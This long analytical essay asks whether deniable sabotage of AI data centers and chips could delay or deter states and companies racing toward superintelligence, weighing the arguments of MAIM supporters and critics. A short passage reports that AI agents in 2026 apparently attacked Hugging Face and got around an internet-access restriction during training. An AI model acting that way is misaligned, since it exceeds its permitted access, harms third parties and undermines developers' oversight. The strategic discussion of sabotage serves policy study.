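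On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones, and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported that some customers had lost data permanently. By September, a handful of Iranian strikes with fairly cheap weapons had put some of the sites out of use for more than six months.

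Most customers lost much less time than AWS did. After the first strike in Bahrain, AWS recommended that they move their work to other regions, and most did so before the second zone failed. In the UAE, most could restart elsewhere from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*. Customers whose only copy of their data was in the damaged zones fared worse. An AI developer would face the same risk if it kept every checkpoint in one place.

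The Gulf strikes hit general cloud data centers, and most of their customers needed only a small part of the world's spare capacity. A developer training a leading model may need tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and few other sites could take over such a run at short notice. The developer might save the model within hours but wait months for somewhere to continue training it. The strikes are therefore good evidence that copied data survives, but weaker evidence that a large AI project could resume quickly.

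Iran's strikes provide little evidence about deniable attacks, because Iran was openly at war and publicly threatened other American technology companies in the Gulf. A saboteur might cause a fire or power failure that looked like an accident at one site, but similar accidents at several of a company's sites within a few weeks would be hard to explain.

### The case that AI development is fragile

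*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against Abecassis and other critics, and argues that states can sabotage the most advanced AI projects. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most AI companies is so lax that well-resourced states can get at the companies' information. They add that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and that powerful states could block them for months or years. Protecting all of this would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind its competitors.

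The Gulf strikes support the first of these claims. According to Help Net Security, one Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana uses an estimated 751 megawatts and 458,000 liters of cooling water. Nobody can hide a site that large. Since the strikes, the UAE has started considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, but it is still far from building one for a leading AI project.

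Although data centers are exposed, destroying the largest ones does little to delay a project in the strike model unless the attacker also stops new chips from arriving. This makes the argument about supply chains more convincing, and the longest delays in the model do come from attacks on the chip supply. But an attacker could hardly deny a blockade or the destruction of a chip plant. Governments can restrict chip supplies without force, as the United States does with its export controls, but they do that openly too.

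Lax security gives a saboteur access but does not determine how long the damage lasts. It matters most before the first attack, because a company that discovers sabotage can separate its systems, check its staff and keep more copies of its models, which makes a second attack harder. These measures also take time, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. If security takes up 10 percent of a project's effort, it could easily delay the project more than the sabotage that prompted it. A saboteur relying on this effect would need the target to overreact, and the added security would also protect the project from thieves.

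Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage can hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can agree on how to verify each other's AI projects. They do not claim it can stop superintelligence forever. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise considers it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, because better algorithms, more hardware and training spread over many locations will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for going beyond today's models. The disagreement is therefore about how long the delay would last. In the strike model, larger attacks could cause a delay of some years, but deniable damage to compute seems able to cause only a much shorter one.

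### Compared with the gap between American and Chinese models

A delay of a few weeks or months could still matter in a close race. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. More recent figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing Chinese and American models, since Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were four months behind overall in May (*Our latest work*) and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October.

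| Attack on a project's compute | Delay or lag | Compared with a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth out of action for six months | About three weeks | About a tenth |
| A tenth always out of action | 1.4 months | A fifth |
| 90 percent lost once, new chips on schedule, after 18 months | 3.3 months | About half |
| 90 percent lost once, regrowth from the survivors | 30 months | More than four times |
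| Open strikes in the strike model, in the last year of development | Up to three years | Up to about five times |

To erase a seven-month American lead by damaging chips, a Chinese saboteur would have to keep about 42 percent of the leading project's compute out of action indefinitely. The true share is probably higher, because better algorithms also help the leader recover. Deniable attacks are more likely to shorten the lead than to remove it. Even shortening it assumes that the Chinese project would keep its pace, which it might not if it is learning from the American models that the sabotage delays.

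Damaging a single company would achieve even less. In September 2026 OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, ahead of the 162 scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A saboteur who delayed OpenAI by two months might only change which American company was ahead.

An American attack on China's compute would probably cause a longer delay. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls make lost chips harder to replace, though Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. If China's compute took 18 months to double instead of nine, every lag in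 the washout table would last twice as long and take twice as long to shrink. But China is already behind, so delaying its projects would not postpone the first superintelligence if an American company was going to build it.

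## Whether deniable sabotage could change an AI project's course

A delay of a few weeks or months would matter much more if the prospect of it persuaded a government to hold back. Supporters of MAIM, the proposal that states deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, expect it would. Critics doubt it, and much of the disagreement is about what a government would gain by stopping.

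### The claim that expected sabotage deters

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja explain it, rivals disrupt an AI project once they see it as an imminent threat, whether or not its owner has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this kind of deterrence needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A government has less reason to start a project it expects to fail, whoever causes the failure.

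In the decision rule, owners carry on if (1 − d)B − k > S, where d is the chance that sabotage ruins the program, B is the program's value if it isn't ruined, k is the added loss from carrying on, and S is the value of stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is about d, and it holds there because sabotage does the same damage whether or not anyone knows who did it. But k and S usually depend on what a particular rival threatens or offers.

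Some other proposals by MAIM's originators require the target to know who sabotaged it. They want states to signal which activities would bring more severe sabotage and, if other communication fails, to use early attacks to convey that a rival has crossed a line. A developer can't understand that warning until it knows that its failure was sabotage and whose line it crossed. American developers would have at least two suspects, China and Russia. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage them because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in Time by MAIM's originators, says that the United States "must make clear" its position on destabilizing rival projects.

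A government could announce such a policy without acknowledging individual operations. Its rivals would then have a good idea of who was responsible, so the operations would be deniable only in the sense that the government had not admitted to them.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to draw a line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and build their own successors. They fear this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or leave nobody in control. David Abecassis, in MIRI's essay on MAIM, objects that a recursion might be over before a rival could detect it and respond. AI systems are also taking over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

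Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. They point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems eager to test that threshold. The comparison supports vague thresholds better than it supports deniable sabotage, because the American threat is public and it would be obvious who had launched a nuclear response.

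### Why critics expect governments to carry on

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, an American research organization, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from developing AI. They wrote that halting development would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The state would lose its program either way, so it might as well try to finish.

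This means setting both k and S to zero in the decision rule. If the program's value, B, is 100 and the chance of ruin, d, is 95 percent, carrying on is worth 5 and stopping is worth nothing. Owners would give up only if they were certain to fail. But this conclusion depends heavily on the two zeros, because a doomed project still uses up money and talent that its owners could save by stopping. If finishing it costs 10, they should stop once d exceeds 0.9.

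Abecassis doubts that d would be nearly that high. He expects sabotage mostly to delay projects, and thinks that delay would not deter a government that sees a chance of world dominance or fears that a rival will achieve it. To apply the rule to a delay, we can ask how often it would make the owners lose the prize. Suppose that a developer's lead over its closest rival is equally likely to be anything from zero to 14 months. The average lead is then seven months, which is the gap between the best American and Chinese models. A three-week delay would lose the developer its lead about 5 percent of the time, and a two-month delay about 14 percent. With k at 10, carrying on is still worth 85 after a three-week delay and 76 after a two-month delay, even if losing the lead means losing everything.

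For this reason Abecassis thinks the threat would have to include wider attacks, such as those on assets unrelated to AI. That would raise k, but at a much greater risk of war. He adds, in MAIM's favor, that governments often avoid risks even when the odds are good. If d is 0.8 and k is 10, the owners have a one-in-five chance of gaining 90 and a four-in-five chance of losing 10. They gain on average, but leaders who feel a loss more than two and a quarter times as strongly as an equal gain would stop. However, fear of a rival's superintelligence might make them take risks they would normally refuse.

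The target of sabotage can also threaten retaliation, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Therefore, d is the chance that a rival attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack ruins the project. If each is 0.5, d is 0.25.

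Deniability makes a state more likely to attack, because a state that expects to escape blame has less to fear from retaliation. But it has to keep the damage small enough to hide its role, which makes the attack less likely to ruin anything.

Mazarr adds in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also expects that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent the attack. If so, the threat of sabotage gives a state with a nearly finished project a reason to hurry.

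### Holding back without giving up AI

The RAND argument assumes that a state has to halt its AI development to escape sabotage, but Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter only projects that attempt a recursion. If rivals attack only those projects, a government can avoid sabotage and still have very useful AI, so S is large.

Suppose that racing to superintelligence is worth 100 to a government if it succeeds and nothing if sabotage stops it, while ordinary AI development is worth 60. On these values alone, the government should stop racing once the chance that sabotage will stop it exceeds 40%. The best argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is therefore that sabotage could change a government's decision without being nearly certain to succeed.

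Deniable sabotage can change a project's course only if the saboteurs leave ordinary development alone. If they ruin half of all AI projects regardless of purpose, racing is worth 50 and ordinary development 30, so the government should race. Unclaimed attacks could easily have this effect, since the same chips and engineers often serve both purposes and the owners may not know which activity provoked the attack. The saboteurs may also not know what a project is for. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it gives the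 owners of a harmless project no reason to expect that restraint will protect them.

The value of stopping also depends on whether the rival behind the sabotage stops. If winning is worth 100 and domination by the rival is worth −50, owners who stop while the rival keeps racing can expect −50. Continuing and failing would leave them no worse off, apart from the cost, so they have a strong reason to continue. If the rival offers to halt too, and a mutual halt is worth 60 to the owners, they should accept once d exceeds about 0.27. An anonymous saboteur can't make that offer, although its diplomats could make it separately.

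Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI development. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game-theoretic model of the race to include risks such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. A government that fears losing control of its own superintelligence values winning the race less and a mutual halt more, even without sabotage.

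The table shows what each side assumes about the decision.

| Position | d, the chance that sabotage ruins the project | k, the added cost of carrying on | S, the value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | High, because rivals can keep escalating | Considerable, because the project needs protection and faces growing pressure | High, because safer AI work can continue |
| Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr | High, for the sake of argument | Nothing beyond the loss of the project | Nothing |
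| MIRI | Low, because sabotage mostly delays | High only if rivals also attack other assets | Small compared with the prize |
| Wildeford and Delaney | Uncertain, because rivals may not dare to attack or may fail | Uncertain, because the target can threaten retaliation | Depends on an agreement that both sides can verify |

The low estimates of d fit deniable sabotage better than the high one does, because Hendrycks and Khoja's case for a high value relies on the ability to escalate. The higher steps on their escalation ladder are open attacks.

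### What Delaney's 25 percent means

Delaney estimated the probability of each step in a version of the argument in which China tries to stop the United States. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70 percent |
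| China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60 percent |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60 percent |
| All three | About 25 percent |

By Delaney's estimates, sabotage is more likely to delay US AI development than to make the United States give in. He defines the second step so that the attacks have already caused a six-month delay, which makes the chance of such a delay 70 percent of 60 percent, or 42 percent. The overall chance that the United States gives in is about 25 percent, leaving a 17 percent chance that sabotage causes a delay without making it give in. Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, which seems too low by his own definitions.

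The figure also excludes cases where deterrence in the strict sense succeeds. If the United States decided not to race because it expected sabotage, China would have nothing to attack, and the second step would not occur. Delaney mentions this possibility but doesn't estimate it separately.

The 25 percent figure is almost certainly too high for deniable sabotage. The attacks Delaney considers range from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, and he thinks China is much less likely to choose the severe ones. The milder, deniable ones would probably delay a project by less than three months, so they would rarely get past the second step.

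One reader answered Delaney with estimates of 90, 95 and 70 percent, which multiply to about 60 percent. But the 95 percent was the chance that China would try low-level sabotage, whether or not it delayed the United States by six months. The same reader put the chance of direct strikes at only 20 percent. The two sets of figures are therefore compatible with the view that China would very probably try deniable sabotage but would probably not achieve much.

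### Whether developers would blame themselves

Hidden sabotage might discourage developers if they mistook it for their own incompetence, as Stuxnet's makers hoped Iran's engineers would. Abecassis expects AI developers to notice interference early, but the operators at Natanz also noticed that their centrifuges were breaking and still did not know the cause.

AI developers have better means of finding the cause of a fault than Iran had, because Iran could not run a broken centrifuge again. Developers can return to a checkpoint and repeat the same stretch of training with the same data on different chips. If the fault disappears, the original chips or the software running on them are the likely cause. If it comes back, the data or the design is suspect. Neither result proves sabotage, and large runs never repeat exactly, but the engineers could rule out many of their own mistakes.

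AI developers can also compare themselves with competitors, since several companies train similar models by similar methods and release new ones every few months. A developer whose training runs kept failing might conclude that its team was worse than its competitors' teams, but it would be unlikely to conclude that the technology did not work. It might even stop competing, but that would not change the country's course.

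Publicizing the ability to sabotage weakens the effect further. In Vićić and colleagues' model, a hidden attack loses most of its effect once the target is fairly sure that its enemy is highly capable. MAIM's supporters want states to make their ability to sabotage AI projects well known, which would remove most of whatever effect the target's self-doubt could have.

Delaney describes a different kind of doubt, about whether a finished model is safe to use. China might tamper with an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then not trust the model with military tasks. This lowers B rather than raising d, because the project succeeds but is less useful. Suppose that military uses account for 40 of a program's value of 100, and that d is 0.1 and k is 10. Giving up those uses would reduce the value of carrying on from 80 to 44, which is still well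 above zero. A false claim is easy to make, so the owners might not believe it. Real tampering could leave a powerful model with a hidden flaw, which a saboteur worried about dangerous AI would not want.

AI developers halted some of their work in 2026 after incidents that they traced to their own systems, not to saboteurs. According to Axios, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer after finding that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported. Evidence of danger can thus persuade a developer to stop for a while. But if developers came to expect tampering, they might blame saboteurs for such behavior and dismiss a real warning.

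### What could happen in the time gained

Even if sabotage persuades nobody, a delay might allow time to reach an agreement, develop ways to verify it, or research how to make AI safe. Some diplomacy is already under way. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

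But an agreement would probably take far longer to negotiate than the delay deniable sabotage could provide. Iran and the six powers needed 20 months to turn their interim deal into the 2015 agreement, and inspectors already knew how to monitor enrichment plants. Methods for monitoring AI are still at an early stage. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted data center inspections, and find the early work promising. Keeping a tenth of a project's compute disabled would delay the project by only 1.4 months, which might help only negotiators who had almost finished.

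Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be slow to accept verification unless they are pressured, and that the threat of sabotage would provide that pressure. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state has to know which projects are dangerous before it can threaten the right ones, but the threat is supposed to be how it gets that knowledge. Sabotage could also make a government less willing to let inspectors in, because they would have to know where it keeps its chips, and a saboteur would want the same information. Iran's mission in Vienna gave a similar reason for keeping inspectors away from the country's bombed sites.

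Safety research benefits from a delay only if it continues while the project waits. Many safety researchers need chips and access to the newest models, so an attack on a developer's compute slows them too. Researchers elsewhere could continue, and some of their work needs little computing power, so the delay would still help somewhat. In a race, though, sabotaging a cautious leader reduces the time it has to test a model before a rival catches up. If a developer is seven months ahead and sabotage delays it by two months, it has only five months left for safety work.

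According to the strike-model paper, time gained by force is also of poor quality. An open attack shows the victim that the attacker seriously threatens its security, so the victim has less reason to treat the attacker generously if the victim wins the race. The two countries then spend the extra years racing harder or setting up monitoring that the victim is desperate to evade. The attack would also do little for safety, because the victim would probably move its projects to dispersed, hardened sites under military control and prioritize AI that could defeat the new threat.

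This argument is persuasive for open strikes, where the delay could be years. Hidden sabotage would cause less of this hostility while it stayed hidden, but would also delay the project much less. Once the owners suspected it, they would probably respond in the same way on a smaller scale.

Hendrycks and Khoja see some benefit even in that response. They argue that a rival protecting its AI projects must divert resources from research, and that if it also refuses to negotiate, other states will know it has belligerent intentions. Protection does divert resources, but after an anonymous attack it is poor evidence of intentions, because a developer with peaceful plans would also want better security.

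Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed making AI harder to sabotage. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that they disperse and harden their facilities in case one breaks the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, partly to avoid disrupting American progress in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. In the decision rule, hardening lowers d, so owners have less reason to stop. Advocates of hardening hope that governments with less to fear from attack would also be less likely to start a war. Hardening is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of war, but it gives up most of the leverage that MAIM needs to slow the race.

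### Companies and governments

Most of this debate treats each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney considers that fairly accurate for China, but in the United States private companies make many of the important decisions about AI. A company is probably easier to stop than a government. It wants revenue more than world dominance, it has investors and insurers to satisfy, and it cannot threaten to retaliate.

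But one company's decision to stop may change little, because its customers, engineers and chip orders can go to a competitor. Sabotage may also bring in a government that cares more about winning. With d at 0.6 and k at 10, a company that values its project at 20 should give up, since carrying on is worth −2. If the government takes over the project and values it at 100, carrying on is worth 30. Delaney expects Washington to become more involved if China attacks American projects, and the strike model's author thinks strikes would encourage nationalization.

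A government might also do nothing. Abecassis suggests officials may let companies continue because they fear interfering would hurt the country's chance of winning. In that case, a saboteur who wanted to coerce the United States would have to persuade several competing companies, none of which could promise that the others would stop. An agreement with Washington would be more useful to the saboteur, but only if Washington was willing and able to impose it on the companies.

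Chinese decision-making may be less unified than it looks from outside. One of Delaney's readers imagined a group of elderly party leaders whose technology executives keep assuring them that China is only slightly behind. These leaders might never see American AI as a threat to their rule. They might also dismiss the effects of sabotage on Chinese projects if the executives had reason to play down the damage.

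### CNAS's options for stopping China

Stokes's report assumes a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, exists or is close. Its recommendations include a scenario exercise for policymakers to explore when and how Washington might try to prevent a Chinese AGI.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the options Stokes discusses for the country that is behind. That country could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The final and, he says, most dangerous option is to use missiles and bombs. The headline makes the report sound more hawkish than it is. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes wants American agencies to study such scenarios and work out what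 intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures.

These options mainly serve delay. They disable systems, and their low risk of retaliation suits a state that wants to do damage quietly. A state trying to coerce China would care at least as much about whether Beijing understood its demand. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and the United States could use them to state its terms. Sabotage would then show what the United States could do if China refused, but Beijing would have little doubt about who was responsible.

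Other findings in the report make coercion look less necessary. Stokes thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that China's AI community does not orient itself around AGI the way Silicon Valley does. If China is not racing to build AGI, there is little to coerce it to stop. An attack might convince Beijing that AGI is worth far more than it had thought, which would raise B.

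The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded in an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which called the report's language indistinguishable from terrorism, declared that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", and called for open international cooperation on AI. A newspaper editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do under attack, especially since this one was mainly about bombing rather than covert sabotage. But it suggests that open threats against AI projects would make it harder for Beijing to be seen giving in, so a private demand backed by deniable sabotage would have one advantage over an open threat.
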